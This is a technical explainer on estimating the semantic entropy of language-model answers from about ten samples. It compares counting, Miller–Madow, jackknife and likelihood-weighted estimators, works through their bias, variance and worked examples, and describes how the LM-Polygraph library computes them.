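# Estimating semantic entropy from few samples: counting, likelihood-weighted, missing-mass and Bayesian estimators

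## What semantic entropy is and why it has to be estimated

Semantic entropy measures how widely a language model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. It is zero if the model's answers always mean the same thing, however they are worded, and high if the meaning changes from attempt to attempt. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a general test for answers that a model is likely to have made up. Semantic entropy is defined over every answer the model could give. Nobody can list all of those, so in practice people estimate it from about ten sampled answers, and different estimators give different figures.

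### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws the next token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the sequence probability, which is the chance that the model produces this answer word for word.

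That product has to include the probability of the end token. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, show why with a question about where St Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. Suppose the answer begins with "vatican" with probability 0.8, and the model then either stops (probability 0.6) or adds "city" and stops (0.4). The answer "vatican" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Without the end token, "vatican" would seem to have probability 0.8, which is the total probability of all answers that start with "vatican", including "vatican city".

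A setting called temperature changes all of these numbers. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens and a value above 1 spreads it more evenly. Temperature also changes the distribution over meanings. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to one question from one model at a temperature of 0.5, a common default, and ten more at a temperature they had fitted on a separate set of questions. The two sets of answers gave different distributions over meanings.

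Semantic entropy also depends on other sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but at each step they considered at most the 50 likeliest tokens, and only as many as were needed to cover 90% of the probability. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy is therefore specific to one model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings, so studies with different settings estimate different quantities even when they use the same model and questions.

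### From wordings to meanings

Most answers can be worded in many ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer. A measure that treats them as two answers comes out high even though their meanings agree.

Entropy is the standard measure of spread for a set of probabilities. For meanings c with probabilities p(c) it is

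H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

with the sum running over all the meanings. If one meaning has all the probability, H is 0. If K meanings are equally likely, each of them contributes (1/K) log K and the total is log K, the largest value that K meanings can give. Natural logarithms put the result in nats, the unit for every entropy from here on; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Two equally likely meanings give 0.69 nats, four give 1.39 and ten give 2.30.

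Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats over both wordings and meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because only two meanings remain, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

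To decide which answers share a meaning, they used a smaller language model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from (is entailed by) another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other when read together with the question. The question is needed because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own and entails nothing. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 for the same task.

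Clustering mistakes are still possible, and some are matters of judgement. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure put these answers in separate clusters, although the reference answer gave only the year. All the estimators discussed below start from finished clusters and inherit any errors in them.

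Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, write f for the function that maps each possible answer to its meaning. Applying f to an answer drawn at random from the model gives a random meaning. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of that random meaning, which is the H above computed with the model's true probabilities. It doesn't depend on the number of answers sampled, so drawing more answers changes only the estimate.

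The literature does not always distinguish between semantic entropy and its estimators. Farquhar and colleagues use "semantic entropy" for an estimator that weights each cluster by the sequence probabilities of its answers, and "discrete semantic entropy" for one that counts the answers in each cluster. Ciosek and colleagues renamed both estimators to reserve "semantic entropy" for the quantity itself.

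Semantic entropy is useful for detecting what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different claim. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A system that detects this variation can decline to answer or look up the answer.

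Semantic entropy does not detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy is low. It can also be high without any mistake if a question has many acceptable answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of such questions, some with hundreds of correct answers.

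### Why the samples are small

Computing semantic entropy exactly would require adding up, for each meaning, the probabilities of all its wordings. A model can compute the probability of any one token sequence, but it doesn't directly give the probability of a meaning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

Sampling gets around this, and with enough answers the choice of estimator would hardly matter, because the share of answers in each cluster approaches the cluster's true probability. But sampling many answers takes a lot of computation. Each answer requires a full run of the model, and the answers must then be compared with each other to group them. In the worst case, M answers require comparing all M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred, and each pair must be checked in both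 directions. Grouping often takes fewer comparisons because if A means the same as B and B the same as C, there is no need to compare A with C. Each new answer can therefore be compared with just one member of each cluster, so ten answers that all agree take only nine comparisons.

Kuhn and colleagues thought the comparisons took little compute relative to generation, since their entailment classifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their largest answering model had 30 billion. But this depends on the set-up. When GPT-3.5 does the comparing, every check is a call to a large language model. Even a small classifier can be slow on modest hardware. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) report that their language-model experiments on five models and six datasets took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, and that the grouping then took roughly three days of continuous running on a CPU. Ciosek and colleagues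 consider even ten generations per question too much compute for many practical uses.

Ten answers per question has nevertheless become the usual sample size. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten and reported that fewer than twenty were often enough. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten for question answering, but for checking single claims in biographies they used three new answers plus the original claim. In 2025 McCabe and colleagues called ten a "typical" sample size, partly because so much earlier work had used it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives five or ten as the usual range for methods that compare several answers. But the early finding that a small sample is enough concerned how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and a score can do that fairly well while still being far from the model's semantic entropy.

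### Bias, variance and AUROC

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. Here the sample is ten clustered answers, possibly with their sequence probabilities, and the unknown quantity is the semantic entropy. Applying the same rule to another ten answers to the same question would give a somewhat different guess.

Imagine doing this many times over. The bias of the estimator is the average guess minus the true value, so a negative bias means that the guesses run low. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, and it measures how much the result depends on the luck of the draw. Averaging the squared distance from the true value instead gives the mean squared error. As Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, set out, the three are tied together:

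mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true entropy is 1.0 nats and a rule produces guesses that average 0.8 with a variance of 0.09. Its bias is −0.2, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A second rule with no bias but a variance of 0.16 has a mean squared error of 0.16, which is worse. Removing bias reduces the mean squared error only if the variance rises by less than the squared bias falls, and with ten answers it can easily rise by more.

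No estimator that uses only the counts can remove the bias entirely. For a fixed number of answers n, its expected value is a polynomial in the meaning probabilities, of degree at most n. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every distribution a model might have. McCabe and Huang state the general result that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists, and add that estimators with low bias may have high variance.

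Measuring bias on a real model is also difficult because the true entropy is unknown. McCabe and colleagues drew a hundred answers to each question, computed the version of semantic entropy that weights clusters by sequence probability, and used the result as a stand-in for the true value. They then scored the ten-answer estimates by their mean squared error against it. This is reasonable, but the stand-in is itself an estimate. It omits any meaning that doesn't appear in the hundred answers, so it may well be too low on questions with many rare meanings. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the distribution and therefore knows its entropy, but has to guess what the distributions of real models look like.

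Users mostly care whether the score picks out wrong answers. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy computed over wordings.

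AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every estimate leaves it unchanged, although the estimates may then be badly wrong as entropies. A bias that scales every estimate by the same factor therefore does not affect AUROC, but one that is proportionally larger for some questions can reorder them. Even exact semantic entropy would not generally reach an AUROC of 1, because models make some mistakes consistently and some questions have many right answers.

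### An example with ten answers

The table shows an invented sample of ten answers to one question, all generated at the same temperature. The answers fall into four meanings, A to D. Meaning A appears in two wordings and each of the others in one.

| Meaning | Wording | Times sampled | Sequence probability | Answers in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 4 | 0.30 | 6 |
| A | second | 2 | 0.15 | (same cluster) |
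| B | only one | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | only one | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| D | only one | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The sequence probabilities come straight from the model, so they would be the same in any other sample containing these wordings, whereas the counts vary by chance. A wording with probability 0.30 appears three times in ten draws on average, but here it appeared four times. The single wording of D, with probability 0.02, had only about an 18% chance of appearing at all. C and D are singletons, meanings that occur exactly once in the sample. Estimators that allow for the missing mass, the total probability of the meanings that never appeared, rely heavily on the number of singletons.

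## Counting the answers in each cluster

The discrete estimator uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers as its probability. If n answers fall into k clusters and cluster c holds n(c) of them, its share is q(c) = n(c)/n, and the estimate is

Ĥ = −Σ q(c) log q(c),

with the sum running over the k clusters in the sample. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator, because it plugs observed shares into the entropy formula where the true probabilities belong. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose interfaces return no log-probabilities.

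In the ten-answer example, the clusters hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers. Their shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23 nats, for an estimated entropy of 1.09 nats. The estimate doesn't use the sequence probabilities, so the one answer with meaning D counts for a tenth of the distribution even though its wording has a probability of only 0.02.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

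Suppose a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, so that its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, and we sample two answers. The estimate is 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. No sample can give an estimate above the true value to offset the low ones. A third answer raises the average only to 0.48 nats, which Grassberger (2021) found in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* by simulating 100 million triples of fair coin flips.

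*Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator* points out that the shares are unbiased. For example, a meaning with probability 0.5 has an average share of 0.5 over repeated samples. The entropy calculated from the shares is biased, however, because entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average of distributions is at least as high as the average of their entropies. The shares vary from sample to sample but average to the true probabilities, so the average of the samples' entropies is lower than the true entropy.

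Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, writes the error of a single sample in a form that shows how much is lost:

Ĥ − H = Σ (p(c) − q(c)) log p(c) − Σ q(c) log (q(c)/p(c)).

The first sum averages to zero over repeated samples because q(c) averages to p(c). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from the true probabilities. It is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise. The bias is therefore minus the average divergence, so it is negative for every model whose answers can have more than one meaning.

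Much of this bias comes from meanings that never appear in the sample, because their estimated share is zero and they add nothing to the sum. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) identifies unseen symbols as the main source of the bias. It also gives a second reason why rare symbols matter, which is that −p log p is steepest near zero. A small error in a probability near 0.01 changes the sum about eighteen times as much as the same error near 0.3.

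A small sample of answers can miss some meanings even when there are few of them. McCabe and colleagues considered a model whose r-th most likely meaning has a probability proportional to 1/r. They calculated that ten answers should miss at least one meaning on average when there are more than four. With five meanings, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09, and ten answers miss an average of one meaning.

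### The Miller–Madow correction

If every meaning is likely to turn up many times, the divergence is close to half of Σ (q(c) − p(c))²/p(c). The average of (q(c) − p(c))² is p(c)(1 − p(c))/n, so each meaning contributes (1 − p(c))/n on average, and K meanings together contribute (K − 1)/n. Half of that is the leading term of the bias:

bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2n).

Here K is the number of possible meanings, seen or unseen. The formula does not include their probabilities, and doubling the number of answers halves the bias.

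This approximation is rough for small samples. Paninski also showed that, for any n, the bias lies between −log(1 + (K − 1)/n) and 0 and moves closer to 0 with every further answer. With 50 possible meanings and ten answers, the leading term gives a bias of −2.45 nats, but the actual bias can be no lower than −1.77. The approximation fails here because most of the meanings are unlikely to appear even once.

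The Miller–Madow correction, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Miller, adds the leading term back:

Ĥ_MM = Ĥ + (k − 1)/(2n).

In the example it adds 3/20 = 0.15 and raises the estimate from 1.09 to 1.24 nats.

The formula for the bias contains K, but the correction contains k, the number of meanings in the sample. K is unknown, so k is the usual substitute, both in Paninski's paper and in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026). k can be smaller than K but never larger. If the model in the example had eight possible meanings instead of four, the leading term would give a correction of 0.35 nats, but using k would still add only 0.15 for the same sample. The correction falls furthest short when the bias is largest, because a sample that misses many meanings has a k far below K.

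The correction is also always less than half a nat, because a sample of n answers has at most n clusters. If 100 meanings are equally likely, the entropy is 4.61 nats, but ten answers that all differ in meaning give an estimate of 2.30, which the correction raises only to 2.75.

Paninski compares the Miller–Madow correction with the jackknife, which estimates the bias from the sample itself. The jackknife recomputes the entropy n times, leaving out one answer each time, and uses the average drop to extrapolate to a larger sample. In the example, the average over the ten reduced samples is 1.060, so the jackknife estimate is 10 × 1.089 − 9 × 1.060 = 1.35 nats. In a badly undersampled problem, the jackknife recovers about one nat, compared with half a nat for Miller–Madow, but this may still be far too little.

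*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) applies the Miller–Madow correction to language model answers. It splits 128 answers to each multiple-choice question into groups of eight and uses the corrected entropy of the chosen letters to set how much weight each group's vote keeps. The correction can overshoot here. Eight answers with eight different letters get 2.08 + 0.44 = 2.52 nats, more than the maximum possible for ten options (2.30). Sakai and colleagues divide the entropy by log 8 and clip the confidence they derive from it to between 0 and 1.

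Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, sampled five final answers after each step of a model's reasoning. On 300 arithmetic problems, 68.8% of the chains in which the entropy never rose from one step to the next ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. Zhao reports that the result holds after the Miller–Madow correction, but this is not a real test with five answers, because the correction cannot change which splits have higher entropy. Five answers can split into clusters in only seven ways, and splits with more clusters always have higher entropy. The correction adds an amount that grows with the number of clusters, so it leaves their order unchanged and cannot change an AUROC either. With ten answers, the correction sometimes changes the order. For example, a 6–4 split has a higher discrete estimate than an 8–1–1 split (0.67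 against 0.64), but a lower one after the correction.

### Two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1

When there are only a few meanings, we can list every possible sample and compute the bias and variance exactly. Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so its semantic entropy is 0.325 nats.

With probability 0.590, all five answers have the common meaning and the estimate is 0. With probability 0.329, they split 4–1 in either direction and the estimate is 0.500. With probability 0.081, they split 3–2 in either direction and the estimate is 0.673. The chance that all five have the rarer meaning, which also gives an estimate of 0, is one in 100,000. The average estimate is 0.329 × 0.500 + 0.081 × 0.673 ≈ 0.219.

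The estimate averages 0.219 and the true entropy is 0.325, so the bias is −0.106. But no single sample of five gives an estimate near either value. The estimate is 0 in 59% of samples and at least 50% too high in the other 41%. Its standard deviation is 0.27, two and a half times the size of the bias.

The table repeats the calculation for ten and twenty answers and adds the Miller–Madow correction.

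| Answers | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Average with Miller–Madow | Mean squared error with Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.219 | −0.106 | 0.27 | 0.082 | 0.260 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.267 | −0.059 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.299 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.297 | −0.029 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.319 | 0.026 |

The leading term predicts biases of −0.100, −0.050 and −0.025, close to the actual values. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/n but the standard deviation only as 1/√n, so the standard deviation becomes larger relative to the bias as the sample grows. At twenty answers, it is more than five times the size of the bias.

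The correction reduces the bias in every row but increases the mean squared error. It adds nothing to the estimates for unanimous samples, which are too low, and raises the other estimates, many of which are already too high.

That result depends on the distribution. For large n, the variance of the discrete estimator is close to 1/n times the variance of −log p(c), where c is a meaning drawn at random from the model. If two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the values of −log p(c) are far apart (0.11 and 2.30). If all meanings are equally likely, −log p(c) is the same for each, so this leading term of the variance is zero.

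With ten equally likely meanings and ten answers, the true entropy is 2.30 nats and the average estimate is 1.77. The bias of −0.53 is three times the standard deviation of 0.18, so the correction is well worth applying. It raises the average estimate to 2.05 and cuts the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.12. It removes only about half of the bias because ten answers contain, on average, 6.5 of the ten meanings.

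McCabe and Huang found the same pattern in simulations. They drew samples of ten from 72 distributions with 2 to 50 categories. When there were more categories than draws, the discrete estimator tended to have high bias and low variance, and the estimators with the least bias tended to have the highest variance.

### Samples that all agree or all differ

If every sampled answer has the same meaning, the discrete estimate is exactly 0. This result is common, but it is weaker evidence that the true entropy is 0 than it looks. A meaning with probability 0.1 has a 0.59 chance of being absent from five answers, a 0.35 chance with ten and a 0.12 chance with twenty. It takes 29 answers to bring that chance below 0.05.

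Neither correction helps when all the sampled answers fall in one cluster. Miller–Madow adds (1 − 1)/(2n) = 0, and the jackknife also returns 0, since leaving out any one answer doesn't change the estimate. So a model that always gives the same meaning often gets the same score as one that gives a different meaning a tenth of the time. Bayesian estimators can return a positive value because their priors give other meanings some probability.

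If every answer has a different meaning, the estimate is log n, its largest possible value, which is 1.61 nats for five answers, 2.30 for ten and 3.00 for twenty. This limit depends only on the sample size. With a thousand equally likely meanings, ten answers all differ about 96% of the time, and the estimate is then 2.30 although the true entropy is 6.91. Ten different answers would still give 2.30 if there were ten thousand meanings. The Good–Turing and Chao–Shen methods try to correct for this by using the number of singletons to estimate how much is missing.

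### Why no estimator is free of bias

Paninski proved that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, using the fact that entropy is not a polynomial in the probabilities. Information theorists seem to have known this result already, but Paninski had not seen it in print.

A polynomial can still approximate the entropy function closely, and Paninski shows that some estimators have a worst-case bias that falls in proportion to K/n², much faster than the K/n of the discrete estimator. But these estimators balance large coefficients of opposite sign, so their variance is very large. Aiming always to err upwards doesn't work either, because an estimator that stays within the possible range from 0 to log K and whose average is never below the true entropy has to return log K for every sample.

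Grassberger's estimator has one adjustable number per meaning, and its bias vanishes if each is set to (1 − p(c))/p(c). But this requires the true probabilities p(c), which are enough to compute the entropy directly. The variance can also become very large. For two outcomes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the value that removes the bias for the rarer one is 3. That value gave the best results with two draws, but with a hundred draws the variance exploded at any value above 1.4.

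The practical aim is therefore to balance bias and variance. Paninski designed an estimator to keep a bound on the worst-case total error low. On one family of distributions over 200 categories, with 50 draws, its largest error was about a fifth of the discrete estimator's and half of the jackknife's. But it requires the number of categories, which is unknown for a language model's answers. In the simulations in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, the differences between estimators tended to become statistically insignificant as the sample grew.

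### The shortfall on real models

McCabe and colleagues measured how much the discrete estimator underestimates semantic entropy, using five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They computed the estimate from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 answers and divided each result by a reference value, the likelihood-weighted estimate from 100 answers. They averaged these ratios over the questions in each set and then over the sets. At the usual sample sizes, the average was below 1, as the theory predicts.

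The errors differ greatly between kinds of question. With ten answers, the mean squared error against the reference ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with background text. On BioASQ, a biomedical set in which a question can have up to fifteen reference answers, it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04, a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats for an estimate that cannot exceed 2.30. Errors this large suggest bias more than noise, and they resemble the case of many equally likely meanings more than the case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

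The reference value is itself too low on average because it misses any meaning absent from its hundred answers. McCabe and colleagues observe that the likelihood-weighted estimator underestimates in much the same way as the discrete one. They defend their choice of reference by showing that each further batch of ten answers adds little new information well before the hundredth answer. This makes a large error unlikely on questions with few meanings, but it doesn't rule out a long tail of rare ones. For example, 200 meanings with a probability of 0.001 each would together contribute 1.38 nats to the entropy, but a hundred answers would contain only about 19 of them.

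*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports a similar pattern for entropy over whole responses, which depends on wording as well as meaning. The estimate for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64. The true shortfall in semantic entropy is thus probably larger than the ratios suggest. A ratio near 1 at a hundred answers would show only that two estimates from equally large samples agree.

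McCabe and colleagues averaged the ratio of each estimate to its reference value, so they had to drop questions with a reference value of 0. On those questions, all hundred answers agreed and the discrete estimator had no measurable shortfall, so the average covers only questions with some variation. A few questions with very small reference values can also raise the average. If a second meaning has a probability of 0.01, the true entropy is 0.056 nats, but about 9% of ten-answer samples contain that meaning once and give an estimate of 0.325, nearly six times too high. Such questions distorted the results for one model, Gemma-3-12B, on the questions with many correct answers.

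These estimates all assume that the clusters are correct. Splitting one meaning into several clusters raises the estimate, and McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that the whole procedure may then overestimate entropy even though the estimator is biased low. In the ten-answer example, meaning A has two wordings, sampled four times and twice. If the classifier failed to match them, the counts would be 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the estimate would rise from 1.09 to 1.47 nats. The Miller–Madow correction would count the spurious cluster as a real meaning and raise the estimate further, to 1.67 nats. Sampling more answers reduces the estimator's own bias but does not remove the error if the classifier keeps separating the same two wordings.

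## Weighting clusters by sequence probability

The discrete estimator gives every answer the same weight, however probable its wording. Likelihood-weighted estimators instead use sequence probabilities to weight the clusters. As Ciosek and colleagues note, these probabilities are available without extra model calls when the model returns log-probabilities. The literature has two formulas for the weights, and the result of either depends heavily on how the software handles repeated answers, long answers and end tokens.

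### The 2023 formula

Write w(c) for the summed sequence probability of the sampled answers in cluster c. Kuhn and colleagues average the logarithms of these sums over the k clusters in the sample:

Ĥ = −(1/k) Σ log w(c).

In the ten-answer example, with each wording counted once, the sums are 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Their negative logarithms are 0.80, 2.30, 3.00 and 3.91, which average 2.50 nats. But the entropy of four meanings cannot exceed 1.39 nats.

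The formula overestimates entropy because it gives every cluster the weight 1/k, whereas entropy weights each cluster by its probability. Because the sums w(c) add up to at most one, the average of −log w(c) is smallest when every sum equals 1/k. That minimum is log k, the entropy of k equally likely meanings, so the formula never gives a lower value.

Kuhn and colleagues wrongly call the formula an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy. The model with two meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1 has a true entropy of 0.325 nats. If each meaning has a single wording, the formula gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 nats whenever both meanings appear. With ten answers the estimate averages 0.82 nats, and this average approaches 1.20 as the number of answers grows.

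Averaging over the n answers instead of the k clusters removes this error. Each cluster then has its share of the answers, q(c), as its weight:

Ĥ = −Σ q(c) log w(c).

If w(c) were the true probability of the meaning, this estimate would be unbiased, because an answer lands in cluster c with that probability. But w(c) leaves out every wording that did not appear in the sample, so it is too small, its negative logarithm is too large, and the estimate is too high on average. In the example, the estimate is 1.63 nats, compared with 1.09 from counting.

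The excess can be very large for long answers. Suppose a model's answers all have the same meaning, but each is worded differently and has a probability of e⁻²⁰. The probabilities of ten sampled answers add up to 10e⁻²⁰, so the estimate is 20 − ln 10 ≈ 17.7 nats, although the true semantic entropy is 0. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that low-probability sentences have large negative logarithms and dominate the average.

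Their scores nevertheless separated right answers from wrong ones well. With ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, and 0.83 on TriviaQA. The number of clusters alone reached 0.66 and 0.79. Using sequence probabilities therefore improved on counting clusters, mostly on CoQA, but this comparison does not include the discrete estimator.

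### The 2024 formula and its name

Farquhar and colleagues rescale the sums so that they add up to one, and put the results into the ordinary entropy formula:

p̂(c) = w(c) / Σ w(c), Ĥ = −Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c).

In the example, the four sums add to 0.62. Dividing each by 0.62 gives 0.73, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03, and the entropy of these shares is 0.84 nats. The result cannot exceed log k, and as with counting, it is 0 whenever all the answers agree. Rescaling also discards the total of 0.62, which is the share of the model's probability that the sampled wordings cover. Other estimators use this total.

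The formula is called "Rao-Blackwellized Monte Carlo integration", a name McCabe and colleagues also use. Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard way to reduce variance, replaces an estimate with its average over all samples that share some summary, such as the set of wordings that appeared. This leaves the expected value unchanged and cannot increase the variance.

The 2024 formula changes the expected value. If a model has two possible answers, with different meanings and probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and we sample it twice, counting gives the common meaning an average share of 0.9. The rescaled weights give it a share of 1 when only the common meaning appears (probability 0.81), 0.9 when both appear (0.18) and 0 when only the rare one appears (0.01). Its average share is then 0.81 + 0.162 = 0.972. The name "Rao–Blackwellised" therefore does not fit the formula, because a Rao–Blackwellised version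 of the count would still average 0.9.

The name makes sense in the idealised case where the sample contains every wording of every meaning. Then w(c) would be the exact probability of each meaning, and the formula would replace a noisy average of −log p(c) with its exact expected value. Ten answers rarely come close to covering every wording unless the model produces very few distinct answers. Ciosek and colleagues call the formula the "rescaled" estimator, which describes it better.

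### What LM-Polygraph computes

Published code adds more variants. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures for language models, offers two ways to compute the entropy, "mean" and "direct" (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*). According to the documentation, the default, "mean", follows Kuhn and colleagues, but it averages log w(c) over the answers, whereas their printed formula averages over the clusters.

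By default, the code also adds a wording's probability each time it appears, so the sum for a cluster can exceed one. In the example, meaning A gets 4 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.50, and the estimate is 0.77 nats. If ten answers all have the same wording, with probability 0.9, the sum is 9 and the estimate is −log 9 = −2.20 nats. Entropy cannot be negative, so the output is at best a score for ranking questions. An optional setting drops the repeats, which changes the estimate in the example from 0.77 to 1.63 nats.

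The "direct" option, which the documentation credits to a paper on the SDLG method, computes −w(c) log w(c) without rescaling and adds this term once for every answer in the cluster, not once per cluster. In the example this gives 2.84 nats, even without repeats. Neither option is therefore the 2024 formula. Another setting replaces w(c) with the cluster's share of the answers, and with "mean" it reproduces the discrete estimator exactly. Anyone comparing published "semantic entropy" results has to check which of these the software computed.

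### Repeated answers

The 2024 formula also does not specify how many times to count a repeated wording. Ciosek and colleagues write the sum over a set of sequences, which, read literally, includes each wording once. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) writes it over all the sampled answers, so a wording that appears four times counts four times.

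The choice changes the estimate in the example. Keeping repeats gives sums of 1.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, shares of 0.85, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01, and an entropy of 0.54 nats, about half of what counting gives.

The estimate is so low because probability enters twice. A wording s with probability p(s) appears about n·p(s) times among n answers, and each appearance adds p(s) to the sum. Its total contribution is about n·p(s)². As the sample grows, the share of cluster c therefore approaches

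Σ p(s)² over the wordings in c, divided by Σ p(s)² over all wordings.

Squaring the probabilities gives the most likely wordings too much weight. If two meanings have one wording each, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their shares approach 0.81/0.82 = 0.988 and 0.01/0.82 = 0.012 as the number of samples grows. The estimate therefore approaches 0.066 nats, about a fifth of the true 0.325, and more sampling does not correct the error.

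Importance sampling explains where the extra factor comes from. It uses draws from one distribution to describe another, weighting each draw by its probability under the distribution being described divided by its probability under the one sampled from. Here the two distributions are the same, so every answer gets a weight of 1, which gives the discrete estimator. Weighting each answer by p(s) would be right only if the sampler picked all wordings equally often.

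Counting each wording once avoids the problem in the long run, because every possible wording eventually appears and w(c) approaches the true probability of the meaning. The table compares both conventions with the counting estimator for the two-meaning model, whose true entropy is 0.325 nats.

| Answers | Counting: average | Mean squared error | Each wording once: average | Mean squared error | Repeats kept: average | Mean squared error |
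|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.082 | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 0.297 | 0.025 | 0.286 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.069 |

When each distinct wording is counted once, the likelihood-weighted estimate has more bias than the discrete estimator but a smaller mean squared error. It is 0 until both meanings have appeared in the sample and exactly right after that, however the answers split. The discrete estimator is exactly right only when the answers split nine to one, which happens in 39% of samples of ten.

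Weighting works best in this case, because each meaning has only one wording. Suppose instead that two meanings each have probability 0.5, but the first has a single wording and the second has ten wordings with probability 0.05 each. The first meaning's wording almost certainly appears among ten answers and contributes its full 0.5. Each of the second meaning's wordings has only a 40% chance of appearing, so together they contribute 0.20 on average. Rescaling these average contributions to sum to 1 gives shares of 0.71 and 0.29. The estimator therefore gives more weight to the meaning with fewer wordings, although the model assigns both the same probability.

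If each distinct wording is counted once, a wording s contributes p(s)(1 − (1 − p(s))ⁿ) on average. When n·p(s) is small, this is close to n·p(s)², the average contribution with repeats kept. This is usually the case for full-sentence answers, where almost no wording appears twice, so removing repeats has almost no effect and the weights are still approximately squared.

### Length normalisation

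Weighting by sequence probability also favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of ten tokens has a sequence probability of 0.107 and one of twenty tokens has 0.012, so the shorter answer gets about nine times the weight. A few short answers can therefore dominate a sample of sentences.

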